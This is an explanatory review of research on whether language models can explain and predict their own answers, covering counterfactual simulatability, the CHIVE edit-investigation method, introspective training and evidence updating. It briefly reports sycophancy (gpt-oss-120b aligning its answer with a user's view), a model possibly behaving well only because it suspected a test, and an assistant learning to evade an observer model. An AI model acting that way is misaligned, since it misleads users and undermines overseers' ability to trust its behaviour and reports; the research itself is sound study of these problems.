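Edits can agree more closely with human evidence without becoming reliably better at changing the model's answer. With one prompt, the model had to list the words behind its verdict before editing them. This gave the highest agreement with human evidence of any prompt in 15 of 20 combinations of model and task. Compared with the plain prompt, however, it raised the share of successful edits in 11 combinations and lowered it in nine.

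### Using explanations to predict nearby answers

An explanation can be useful without naming an exact edit. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposes counterfactual simulatability as the test of whether an explanation is faithful to the model.

Researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on seven datasets covering subjects such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas. Each model answered a question and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer to a similar question, first without the explanation and then with it. On most of the datasets, the similar question was about another case that differed in one or two features.

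The score is the share of the observers' errors that the explanation removes:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without)/(1 − accuracy without).

GPT-5.2's explanations raised the observers' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.05%, about 35% of the possible improvement. Every model's explanations helped on average, with gains on this measure ranging from 11% for the smallest Qwen model to 37% for a small Gemma model. Model size mattered up to a point, but the leading commercial models did no better than mid-sized open ones.

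A plausible explanation might help observers predict a model's answers even if it revealed nothing about that model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 emphasized the employee's short time at the company, while Claude cited a mixture of pay, seniority, age and education. When the employee's length of service and education were increased, all five observers predicted the answer correctly from the model's own explanation and incorrectly from the other model's.

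Such cases were uncommon, so the average advantage was small. Among the GPT-5 models, their own explanations gave a gain of 35.9%, and other models' explanations gave 31.7%, about nine-tenths as much. The difference was statistically significant in all five model families, so models seem to have some information about themselves that an outsider can't work out from a single answer.

Without an explanation, the observers often predicted that a small change in the case would change the answer when it didn't. Part of the benefit of explanations also came from reducing this error. For gpt-oss-20b, the error rate fell from 35% to 18% of the cases where the answer stayed the same. The two strongest observers predicted more accurately to begin with, and explanations improved their accuracy by only about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others.

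The averages also obscure the fact that some explanations mislead observers. GPT-5.2 faced a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. It chose to stay on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were exchanged, it chose to swerve. For most models, between 6% and 9% of explanations left all five observers with the wrong prediction. For the smallest model, 15% did. Explanations were least useful on the moral dilemmas, where the average gain was 6%.

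People may benefit less than these model observers. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions. For example, a volunteer might see GPT-4's answer to whether a cheetah could outrun a car, then predict its answer for a sports car. When volunteers also saw GPT-4's explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

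A large rise in confidence is bad when accuracy barely rises. One volunteer noted that the explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a persuasive detail that didn't determine the model's answer.

They also used two models as judges. Explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger judge's by about 15. Some of this gain is probably an artifact. On one set of yes/no questions, the weaker judge scored 40.5% without explanations, below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that it often declined to guess. A model judge agreed with the volunteers' predictions only about 60% of the time, so its gains are poor evidence of how much explanations would help people.

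The follow-up question also affected the results. Volunteers gained 6 points when it added relevant facts and lost 2 points when GPT-3.5 had written it.

### Knowing the direction but not the threshold

These results conflict less than the titles suggest. A model might rate a patient as high risk whenever blood pressure is 128 or above, with everything else held fixed. If the patient's pressure is 135 and the model explains that this is too high, an observer can correctly predict a low rating at 110 and a high one at 150. The model can also correctly propose 90 when asked for any edit that would flip the rating, but when asked for the smallest such edit, it may propose 130, which would still be rated high.

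The model can identify which feature affects its answer and in which direction, but not the threshold at which the answer changes. It can therefore pass the 2026 prediction test and the film-review test, but it fails the 2025 test of minimal edits, which depends on the threshold. The 2026 datasets made the threshold even less important by sorting numbers into broad categories, such as "normal blood pressure".

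The studies also used different standards for success. A gain of 35% is an improvement over having no explanation, but it leaves 65% of the observers' errors in place. The 2025 study tested whether each edit was right. An average improvement may be enough for someone comparing two models, but a patient who has been told which blood pressure to aim for needs that number to be correct.

Randomness accounts for some of the failures. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects that tests of explanations often treat a single run as conclusive, although both answers and explanations can change between runs. Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect in 2026 by asking how well an observer would do if it always knew a model's most likely answer. For Qwen3-32B, that observer's gain would be 78%, compared with 36% from the model's actual explanations. Randomness therefore explained less than half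 of the shortfall. The researchers add that a faithful explanation should mention when the model could easily have answered differently, but they never saw one do so.

If a test only checks whether an explanation mentions the factor that mattered, a model can do well by mentioning everything. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* examined this problem across 75 models, including how far models can game such tests. Asking an observer to predict the model's answers from its explanation is a better test, because a list of every feature in the case does little to help the observer predict.

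None of this explains why models don't find their thresholds by trial and error. A model could predict its rating for a patient with a blood pressure of 130, then try 125 if the rating was still high. In 2025 Mayne and colleagues read 30 samples of reasoning from a DeepSeek-R1 model and found no attempt to do this. The model compared the sizes of possible edits correctly, but wrote about the classifier as if it were a separate system that it couldn't inspect.

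Telling the model to predict its own answers hardly helped. With a six-step plan for testing and adjusting each edit, the share of edits that flipped its answer rose from 21.4% to 23.3%, and the researchers noticed that its predictions about itself were often wrong. They suggest that ordinary training doesn't teach this skill because it never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation.

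## Training models to predict what would change their own answers

Researchers teach a model what would change its answer by editing a prompt, sampling new responses, measuring whether the behavior changed, and training the model to predict the result. For the shop's buyer, they would delete the line "this supplier is always late" and have the model answer again 30 times. If 27 of 30 responses recommended a backup order before the edit and 6 of 30 did afterwards, the right answer to "would deleting this line change your advice?" is yes. The label comes from this measurement, so nobody has to judge whether an explanation sounds plausible.

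### From an odd answer to a labeled edit

In most early versions of this method, researchers added a hint to the prompt, such as a suggested answer to an exam question, so they already knew which edit to try. Karvonen and colleagues built a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) that starts from real conversations and has to identify what is causing the model's behavior.

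CHIVE first samples 30 responses from a model to each of thousands of prompts. Most come from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, screens the responses for unexpected behavior that appears at least 30% of the time. It also writes a yes/no question for detecting the behavior in a single response, and this question stays fixed for the rest of the investigation.

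In the animation script that Gemma misread, the function randomNum multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min". With "max" set to 10 and "min" set to 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma wrote that it returns 2 to 9. The fixed question is whether a response puts the top of the range at or near "max".

The investigator then runs 5 to 15 experiments. Each one edits the prompt and samples new responses, and another model answers the fixed question for every response. These are some of the results for randomNum:

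| Prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| Original, with "max" and "min" | 87% (26 of 30) |
| Both names changed to "a" and "b" | 3% (1 of 30) |
| Only "max" changed | 17% |
| Only "min" changed | 7% |
| Names changed to "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Comment added to explain the parameters | 73% |
| Instruction added to look for bugs | 43% |

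The investigator concluded that the two names together suggest a range and override the arithmetic. Finally, a judge model scores how well the experiments support the explanation, on a scale from 1 to 10. CHIVE keeps investigations for testing if they score at least 8 and for training if they score at least 7.

Each investigation produces up to four claims, each predicting that an edit would change the rate of the behavior by at least 30 percentage points. CHIVE labels a claim true if the edit moved the rate by at least 50 points and false if it moved the rate by at most 15. The claim about renaming both parameters is therefore labeled true, and the claim about removing the rest of the script is labeled false. The change to "upper" and "lower" moved the rate by 30 points, so the claim about it gets no label. False claims are not easy to spot, because those edits also seemed promising enough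 for the investigator to try.

The gap between 15 and 50 points makes the labels less likely to be wrong by chance. With 30 responses per prompt, the difference between two measured rates has a standard error of at most 13 points, so chance alone will rarely produce a shift of 50. To save money, Karvonen and colleagues used only 10 responses per prompt for the training data. This raises the maximum standard error to 22 points, so some of the training labels are probably wrong.

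They treat the measured rates as ground truth, but not the investigator's explanations, which can be poorly supported. In the randomNum case, the investigator rejected the idea that Gemma was avoiding mention of a bug in order to be helpful, because the error persisted when the prompt asked for bugs. But asking for bugs halved the error rate, so the error's persistence doesn't rule the idea out.

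### Judging a proposed edit

Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on these claims. Each model is given a claim about an edit after one of its own responses and answers yes or no. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, learned from 36,824 claims that Claude Opus 4.6 had investigated. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B learned from 40,368 claims that it had investigated itself, so the method doesn't need a stronger model as the investigator. This matters for a developer's best model, because there may be no stronger model to investigate it.

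Neither model was trained on planted hints, so hints were a good test of whether the training transferred. In one set of cases, a user gave an opinion before asking whether the author of a Reddit post was in the wrong. In the other, an exam question came with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". The model had to predict whether removing the hint would change its answer, and Claude Opus 4.8 also predicted this from the same transcript. The table shows how often each model predicted a change when the hint had mattered and when it had not.

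| | Opinion: correct yes | Opinion: wrong yes | Exam cue: correct yes | Exam cue: wrong yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 82% | 9% | 83% | 53% |
| Opus 4.8 on Qwen3-8B | 67% | 12% | 75% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, untrained | 0% | 0% | 19% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, trained | 11% | 0% | 45% | 1% |
| Opus 4.8 on Qwen3.5-397B | 32% | 3% | 62% | 3% |

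Before training, the small model almost always said yes and the large one almost always said no. Training taught the small model to tell yes cases from no cases, and it did better than Opus on users' opinions. On exam cues, it still wrongly said yes in half of the harmless cases. The large model still said yes too rarely, although the probabilities behind its answers separated the cases better than the answers did.

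The trained models also did well on behaviors from investigations that Karvonen and colleagues had held out. Some came from WildChat and others from PETRI, a tool in which one model leads another through long scenarios designed to expose misbehavior. Neither trained model trailed Opus by more than 0.03 AUROC on any set. On the full set of WildChat claims, which includes behaviors whose cause is hard to identify, they were slightly ahead, by 0.015 and 0.033.

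### Naming the edit unprompted

The hard part of diagnosing an error is thinking of a possible cause, and anyone who asks a yes/no question about an edit has already done that. Someone who asks whether renaming the parameters would fix Gemma's error must already suspect the parameter names, and could rename them and rerun the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues accept that judging edits has little use in itself. An explanation is more useful because it can point to a cause that nobody had thought of.

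They therefore also trained both models to write out the investigator's findings, including the causes, the experiments that supported them and the ideas that failed. With planted hints, the large model's accuracy at identifying whether the hint had determined its answer rose from 59% to 68%, compared with 64% for Opus. The small model didn't improve. It cited the user's opinion as a cause in 84% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and in 82% of those where it hadn't.

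On the held-back investigations, five observer models predicted the effects of edits with and without the explanations. Explanations from the untrained models didn't help. Those from the trained models helped the weakest observers but made the strongest ones less accurate, because the explanations confidently named specific edits that were often wrong. Strong observers can already predict fairly well from the transcript, so a persuasive error can make their predictions worse, while weak observers have little accuracy to lose.

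This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes a model will state the decisive evidence unprompted. It also contrasts with the 2026 finding by Mayne and colleagues that explanations help observers on average. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the tasks. Mayne and colleagues mostly used cases with a short list of features, whereas CHIVE looks for odd behavior in long, open-ended conversations, where almost any phrase could be responsible.

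The test may understate what the models learned. A long transcript can contain several causes of a behavior, so a correct explanation may be irrelevant to the edit the observer has to judge. When Karvonen and colleagues looked only at behaviors with one clear trigger, the trained models' explanations mentioned it more often than the untrained models' did. But the same system produced the training data and the test, so they treat this result as preliminary.

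The main difficulty may be picking out the right cause from a list of guesses, rather than thinking of it. Karvonen and colleagues gave two older Claude models descriptions of four strange behaviors that other researchers had already explained. For every behavior, the known cause was among a model's first three guesses at least 60% of the time. Karvonen's group expects that a leading model would usually come close to the true cause within 10 to 100 guesses. Training on yes/no claims improves a model's ability to pick out the true cause from those guesses.

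A model could therefore list ten possible edits and rank them by how likely each is to change its answer, and the user could test the top few. If only one of the ten would change the answer and the ranking had an AUROC of 0.8, about two of the other nine would rank above it on average. This seems more promising than training a model to name a single cause.

### Rewarding reasoning that gives the hint away

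Another approach is to train the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) had a second model read this reasoning and predict the first model's answer to a changed question. They trained the first model to imitate reasoning that led to a correct prediction. When the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning until the second model predicted correctly, and training made the original version less likely.

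In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last donut after he had said he was saving it, and added that they thought the answer was no. Before training, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b noted the user's opinion in its reasoning but said it was answering no because the offense was minor. After training, the model was just as sycophantic, but readers could tell from its reasoning. It reasoned that most people would consider the act wrong, wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and still answered no.

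Hase and Potts scored the observer on planted hints by combining the share of influential hints it caught with the share of harmless ones it correctly dismissed. Training raised this score by about 35 points. On one dataset, the share of influential hints the observer caught rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%.

On ordinary questions, where no single phrase explained the model's answer, the gain was about 2 points. The changed question might, for example, ask for the least of something instead of the most. On two of the four datasets, the gain came from the model answering more consistently, not from more informative reasoning. The figures of 35 and 2 aren't on the same scale, because the second is plain accuracy and started above 70%. But training on one kind of question didn't help with the other, so the method doesn't seem to teach a model a general ability to report what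 influences its answers.

When Hase and Potts trained a large Qwen model, its score rose from 34% to 72% on hints in favor of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% on hints against one, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. The model may have learned to mention suggestions rather than to track what influenced it. Training on CHIVE's more varied data transferred more widely, but only for yes/no judgments.

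### Changing the behavior to fit the explanation

If a model's explanation doesn't match its behavior, training can change either one. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) did both in *Self-CTRL*. Their method samples an explanation and a behavior separately, scores how well the explanation predicts the behavior, and uses the score as a reward.

Pres and colleagues tested the method on 100 imaginary coins, each with its own chance of landing heads. A model learned to write sequences of flips for every coin, but was told the chance of heads for only half of them. For the other half, it could produce suitable flips but couldn't state the chance of heads. They then rewarded the model for stating a chance of heads that gave its own flips a high probability.

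This reward is a proper scoring rule, so the model scores highest by reporting what it actually does. On ten coins left out of this training, the fit between its stated and actual rates (R², where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model that had learned the true chances of all the other coins reached 0.62.

The method also worked on refusals. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had described a rule against requests that involve stereotypes, but then wrote an argument for ignoring non-Western thinkers. When Pres and colleagues trained the explanations, a separate model's accuracy at predicting refusals from the stated rules rose from 36% to 92%. When they trained the behavior instead, the failure rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 15.0% to 0.5%, and the model did not refuse many more harmless requests.

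Changing the behavior to match the explanation makes sense when the explanation describes how the model ought to act, but could do harm when it describes an influence that shouldn't be there. Suppose the model falsely tells the buyer that deleting the remark about the supplier would reverse its advice. Training the explanation would correct the statement, but training the behavior would make the advice depend on the remark.

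### Does a model know more about itself than an outsider could?

A model could learn to predict its own behavior the way another model would, by finding patterns in the training examples. It might also use information in its internal state that other models don't have, which researchers call privileged access. Researchers usually test for this by training two models on the same data about the behavior of one of them. If that model then predicts its own behavior better than the other does, it probably has privileged access.

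Results conflict even for the same pair of model families. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict what Qwen would answer if a hint were removed from an exam question. Qwen correctly predicted both whether the answer would change and what it would be in 83.4% of cases, compared with 58.1% for Llama. Without training, Qwen did so in 8.9% of cases.

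Karvonen and colleagues ran the same kind of test on CHIVE's claims, with 23,944 training examples for each model. They trained Qwen and Llama to predict both themselves and each other. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it.

They offer two possible reasons for the conflict. Privileged access may be a fragile effect that depends on the models and the task. Or it may take more data to appear on a broad task, because both models must learn the target's general habits before any inside information can give one of them an advantage.

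The hint task may also allow a shortcut. Qwen can predict what it would answer without the hint by ignoring the hint and answering the question again. If Llama tried to predict Qwen's answer this way, it would get its own answer, which often differs from Qwen's. Gemma has no such simple way to predict how often it would misread a function after someone renamed the parameters. If this is right, the advantage that Li and colleagues found is real but limited to behavior that a model can quickly re-enact.

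Other evidence is just as divided. Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage for a model's own explanations. It also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason at length before answering, so access to hidden reasoning can't be its only source. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which models were no better at guessing their own temperature (the setting that controls how random their outputs are) than another model's.

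Karvonen and colleagues found that three tools for reading a model's internal state didn't help Opus predict how edits would affect Gemma. Opus's AUROC was 0.814 without any tool and between 0.808 and 0.812 with one. When a tool translated internal states into sentences, the sentences often mentioned both the edited feature and the behavior, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the claims where this was true. These states may not contain the causal information, or current tools may fail to extract it.

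The largest reported advantage comes from *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), which added a second role to Qwen3.6-27B. This "observer" shares the assistant's weights and answers questions about what the assistant did or would do. In two of the paper's five tests, the observer must say whether an edit would change the assistant's answer. One question is whether a verdict would have changed if the user hadn't given an opinion. The other is whether an estimate, such as the number of spots on all the world's giraffes, would change if a high number triggered a donation to a bad cause.

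Across the five tests, the observer had an average AUROC of 0.907, while two larger outside models trained on the same data scored 0.684 and 0.647. This gap probably exaggerates the benefit of privileged access. GLM-5.3, another outside model, scored 0.828 by reading the transcripts, without this training, so the two trained outside models were a weak comparison. A strong outside model with the same training might have come much closer to the observer.

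CHIVE's data contributed little to the score of 0.907, since an earlier stage of training without them had already reached about 0.90. The data helped when the observer reasoned before answering. In this second stage, the observer estimated how often a behavior would appear after an edit, and a Brier score comparing the estimate with the measured rate determined the reward. Training on this task and some multiple-choice questions raised the observer's AUROC from 0.719 to 0.823, about the same as GLM-5.3's score when it also reasoned first.

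### Explanations that keep up with a changing model

Training a model to explain itself can also change how it behaves, so its training labels may describe an earlier version of the model. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found in *Introspective Coupling* that the model's explanations can still match its changed behavior. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behavior, with a penalty for departing from it, but the behavior still changed somewhat. For example, the original model might answer A with a hint and B without it, while the trained model answers B both times. The label that removing the hint changes the answer would then be wrong for the trained model.

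In such cases, the trained model's explanations matched its new behavior and contradicted the labels 79% of the time with exam hints, 82% with Reddit posts and 63% with refusals. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. Without the penalty, the model drifted further, and its explanations fit the original model's behavior better than its own new behavior.

The model's explanations and behavior seem to depend on shared internal computations. When Guo and colleagues copied parts of the model's internal state from one prompt to another, the copies that changed its answer tended to change its explanation too. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the penalty.

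They also taught the model answers to nonsense questions in an invented vocabulary, without explanations. It then predicted with 90.5% accuracy how removing a hint would affect its answers to those questions. The labels couldn't have taught it this directly, so the experiment supports some form of privileged access. However, each of these models was trained on explanations for one narrow task, and in two of the three tasks the model could take the shortcut of answering the question again.

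Coupling can appear even when some labels are wrong. In an experiment with random errors, it appeared when at least 70% of the labels agreed with the model's current behavior, but not at 60%. That threshold isn't universal, because labels describing Llama's behavior also produced coupling in Qwen, though only 53% of them matched Qwen's own behavior at the start. Qwen's accuracy at explaining itself was 69% with Llama's labels, instead of 88%.

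On CHIVE's broader task, however, keeping the behavior fixed didn't make Qwen3-8B better at judging edits. Karvonen and colleagues added a similar penalty during training, and the model's ordinary behavior barely changed. The penalty could still be useful, because a developer could add this training to a finished model with little effect on how it responds to users.

### Asking the model or asking an outsider

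If privileged access turns out to be strong on varied, realistic behavior, the model is the best source on what would change its answer. This would matter most for leading models, since no stronger outside model exists to read their transcripts. Developers could also reuse one set of labels through many rounds of training, as Guo and colleagues suggest.

If CHIVE's result holds instead, an outsider with the same training would predict the model just as well. The choice would then depend on cost and trust. A trained Qwen3-8B judges edits about as well as Opus 4.8 and is far cheaper to run, but the same would be true of another small model with the same training. A developer can also leave a separate model unchanged while the main model trains. When both roles share the same weights, training that gives the assistant bad habits could corrupt its reports about them. *Training Language Models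 for Introspective Oversight* similarly advises developers not to reward the assistant according to the observer's reports, because doing so could teach the assistant to evade the observer.

The buyer needs neither kind of prediction, because deleting one line and rerunning the prompt takes seconds. Predictions are more useful when each run takes a lot of time or compute, or when no clean edit exists. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a model that may have behaved well because it suspected it was being tested, but never wrote this down. Researchers can't delete an unwritten suspicion from a prompt, so they couldn't check the model's prediction or an outsider's. They would have to decide whether to trust either one based on how accurate its predictions had been for edits they could run.

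## Whether answers move correctly when the evidence arrives

Suppose the model tells the buyer that a missed sailing would raise the chance of a late shipment from 40% to 85%. The buyer calls the port, learns that the ship did miss its sailing, and tells the model. If the model's estimate stays at 40%, its statement was useless as a prediction of how its answer would change, even though it named the right fact.

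The estimate can also move in the wrong direction, perhaps to 30%. It can move too little, to 45%, or too much, to 99%. And it can move because of irrelevant material, such as a remark that the ship has a new coat of paint.

*DeltaLogic* (2026) measures two of these failures by changing a premise in a logic problem and asking the model again. Inertia is the share of cases in which the answer should change but doesn't, and over-flip is the share in which it should stay the same but changes. Qwen3-4B had 60% inertia and no over-flips, while Phi-4-mini had 20% inertia and 10% over-flips, though each model was tested on only 20 problems. Qwen3-0.6B never over-flipped either, but it replied "uncertain" to every edited problem.

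The size of a move is easiest to judge in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) uses changes in log-odds to measure how experimental results shift models' forecasts. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) splits an update into two parts:

new log-odds = (1 + a) × old log-odds + push from the evidence.

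For an ideal reasoner, a is zero and the push is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. A missed sailing has a ratio of 8.5, which raises a probability of 40% to 85%. If a is −1, the model ignores its prior and uses only the evidence. A model came close to this in *AutoDiscovery* (2025), which gave it 25 facts supporting a hypothesis it strongly believed and 25 contradicting it. Its belief dropped to 51%, whereas combining its prior with the evidence by Bayes' theorem gave 74%.

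### When a model can see its own answer

Psychologists can't easily make someone forget an answer to test how that person would then respond to new evidence. With a language model, researchers can delete the answer from the prompt. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) did this with Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*.

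The researchers asked Gemma 2,000 questions, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. A second prompt gave advice attributed to another language model, stated that model's accuracy, and asked for a final answer. The researchers invented the adviser, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer, and could set its accuracy anywhere from 50% to 100%. They either left Gemma's first answer visible or replaced it with "xx". They measured confidence from the probabilities Gemma gave to the letters "a" and "b", rescaled to match its accuracy.

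Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the adviser disagreed, the rates were 85.0% with the answer hidden and 39.2% with it visible. Showing Gemma its first answer raised its confidence by about 21 percentage points, although this gave it no new information.

The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model. Gemma was also not just copying the visible answer. In an easy task about even numbers, it changed the answer in 74.5% of cases when the researchers had replaced its answer with a wrong one, and in 8.8% when its real answer was visible.

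Gemma also gave too much weight to disagreement. When its first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' theorem, while supporting advice moved it 1.095 times as far as it should have. If a model is 75% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, its confidence should fall to 56%, so it should keep its answer. If its confidence fell 2.58 times as far, it would drop to 27% and the model would switch.

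Even worthless advice affected Gemma's answers. An adviser with 50% accuracy on two-option questions is no better than a coin toss, yet Gemma switched answers more than half the time when such an adviser disagreed and Gemma's confidence was below about 77%. Ordinary variation between runs accounts for some of this switching.

The two biases can offset each other. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma's final confidence in its first answer averaged 30 points below the ideal if that answer was hidden, and 9 points above if it was visible, as in an ordinary conversation. Someone who tested the model only in ordinary conversations might conclude that it weighs criticism fairly well.

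GPT-4o, o1-preview and a larger Gemma 3 model also favored answers they could see. Kumaran and colleagues have since published the work in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so the effect sizes may not hold for current ones. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) repeated experiments from mid-2024 on newer models, which behaved noticeably differently.

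Newer models still give in to complaints that contain no evidence. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, tested five Gemini models on reviewing code. After a mistaken complaint, the weakest abandoned correct work in 28% of cases and the strongest, Gemini 4.0 Argon, in 9%. The rates fell to almost zero when the models wrote down their main claims, the supporting checks and their confidence before reading the complaint. Writing the same record after reading the complaint helped very little. On a small set of professional reports, however, Argon did slightly worse with the record.

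Simply telling a model to stand firm makes it ignore real mistakes. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) therefore distinguishes messages that only express disagreement from messages that supply evidence. A model should resist mere disagreement without becoming less responsive to evidence.

### True, conflicting and irrelevant evidence

In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o a question with a passage that supported the right answer, contradicted it, or came from another question. The table shows the models' stated confidence and accuracy on science questions.

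| Passage | GPT-3.5 confidence | GPT-3.5 accuracy | GPT-4o confidence | GPT-4o accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 67.0% | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| True | 94.3% | 84.1% | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| Conflicting | 82.7% | 57.2% | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| Irrelevant | 71.4% | 53.0% | 86.1% | 70.0% |
| True plus conflicting | 94.5% | 84.7% | 97.7% | 90.5% |

True evidence had the right effect. Irrelevant passages, which should have changed nothing, cut both GPT-3.5's confidence and its accuracy by 14 points. Passages from an unrelated subject did less harm than passages from the same subject, perhaps because they were easier to recognize as irrelevant.

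Conflicting evidence could make a model more confident. On grade-school math problems, misleading solutions raised GPT-3.5's confidence from 74.0% to 93.1% while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%.

These averages don't track belief in a single answer, because a model states its confidence in whichever answer it gives. In an illustration by Kim and colleagues, a passage falsely states that animals get their energy from chloroplasts, and the model answers "chloroplasts" with 80% confidence. If it had been 90% confident in mitochondria beforehand, its stated confidence would have fallen by only 10 points even though it had changed its answer.

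Worthless evidence can also lead a model to answer when it shouldn't. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) found that agents declined to answer unknowable questions when given no supporting material, but answered when shown a professional-looking panel of indicators. They answered just as readily when the indicators were fabricated.

### Stated beliefs, bets and challenges

If a model's beliefs are consistent, its answers to related questions determine how much new evidence should change its estimate. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, gave models some of a patient's measurements, asked for the probability of diabetes, and then revealed the remaining measurements. They also asked how likely those measurements would be if the patient did or did not have diabetes, and used Bayes' theorem to calculate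 the posterior probability of diabetes that each model's answers implied.

The mean squared gap between the implied and actual posteriors was 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B, the most consistent model (a typical gap of about 24 percentage points), and about 0.25 for Gemini 2.5 Flash (about 50 points). Every model except GPT-4o predicted the diagnosis less accurately after seeing the extra evidence than before.

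The prompt required a one-letter reply, which may have made the models look worse than they are. *DERELAB* (2026) found that Qwen3-32B's confirmation bias was among the strongest in the test when the model did not reason at length, and that letting it do so suppressed the bias.

Pal and colleagues also asked the models to bet on open forecasting questions after giving them the market's probabilities. A model that gives an event 60% when the market gives it 40% should bet that it will happen. At most 79% of any model's bets were on the side its own probability favored, and often most of the GPT models' bets were on the wrong side. The prompt may have contributed by describing the market as fair, which could suggest that neither side was worth backing.

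In another experiment, the researchers told the models that their answers were incorrect and recorded whether the models defended them. A consistent model should defend its confident answers more often. On the researchers' scale, doing this would score 1 and doing the opposite would score −1. GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. Llama scored −0.89 on one set of factual questions, so it was more likely to give up the answers it was most confident in.

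Not every study finds such a gap between belief and action. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) used a judge model to infer reasoning models' beliefs from their written reasoning. The models' choice of experiments closely matched these inferred beliefs, and the models didn't stick to their initial views.

### The same probability, held more or less firmly

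A stated probability doesn't show how far new evidence should move it. Someone who has seen one head in two coin tosses and someone who has seen 20 in 40 can both predict heads with 50% probability. If both started out considering every possible bias of the coin equally likely, one more head should raise the first person's probability to 60% and the second's to only 51%.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured this firmness in nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They gave each model 64 tosses, either as a full list or as totals of heads and tails, and then added new tosses. From the resulting shift they calculated how many new tosses the old belief was worth:

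weight = number of new tosses × (effect of the old evidence / effect of the new).

The weight should have been 64 for both formats. It ranged from 20 to 53 for the list format and from 9 to 151 for the totals format, and the largest model was no closer to 64 than the smallest. When the models wrote out the counts while reasoning, the weight was between 58 and 67.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger models' updates agreed better with Bayes' theorem. The two findings are compatible because the 2025 study measured the correlation between expected and observed updates, which would be perfect even for a model that always moved twice as far as it should.

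### Training confidence to follow the evidence

A model that detected when it had enough evidence could wait to answer until the decisive fact arrived. In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) train models to do this using SuffiCE (Sufficiency Confidence Estimation). They take problems with known answers and show a model different subsets of the evidence. For a medical case, it might see the patient's history alone, then the history with an X-ray, then both with a biopsy. The model answers ten times from each subset, and the share of correct answers is its success rate for that subset.

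A copy of the model then learns to predict this rate before any answer exists. It sees the same evidence and a prompt with two possible replies, A for "answer now" and S for "seek more information". Its confidence is the probability of A relative to S:

c = exp(ℓ_A)/(exp(ℓ_A) + exp(ℓ_S)),

where ℓ_A and ℓ_S are the model's raw scores for the two letters. With p̂ for the success rate, training minimizes

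loss = −p̂ log c − (1 − p̂) log(1 − c).

This is a proper scoring rule, so the expected loss is lowest when c equals the true chance of a correct answer. Ten samples give only a rough estimate of that chance, but the errors average out.

Calibration alone would not be enough. Suppose a model diagnoses a patient correctly 20% of the time from the history and 100% of the time with a biopsy. If it always reports 60% confidence, it is calibrated across the two cases, but a doctor can't use that confidence to decide whether to order the biopsy. Li, Shung and Stadie therefore also require confidence to change by as much as the success rate does. They prove that the squared error is the sum of the error in each problem's average and the error in the changes between its subsets. Here, the first is zero and the second is 0.16.

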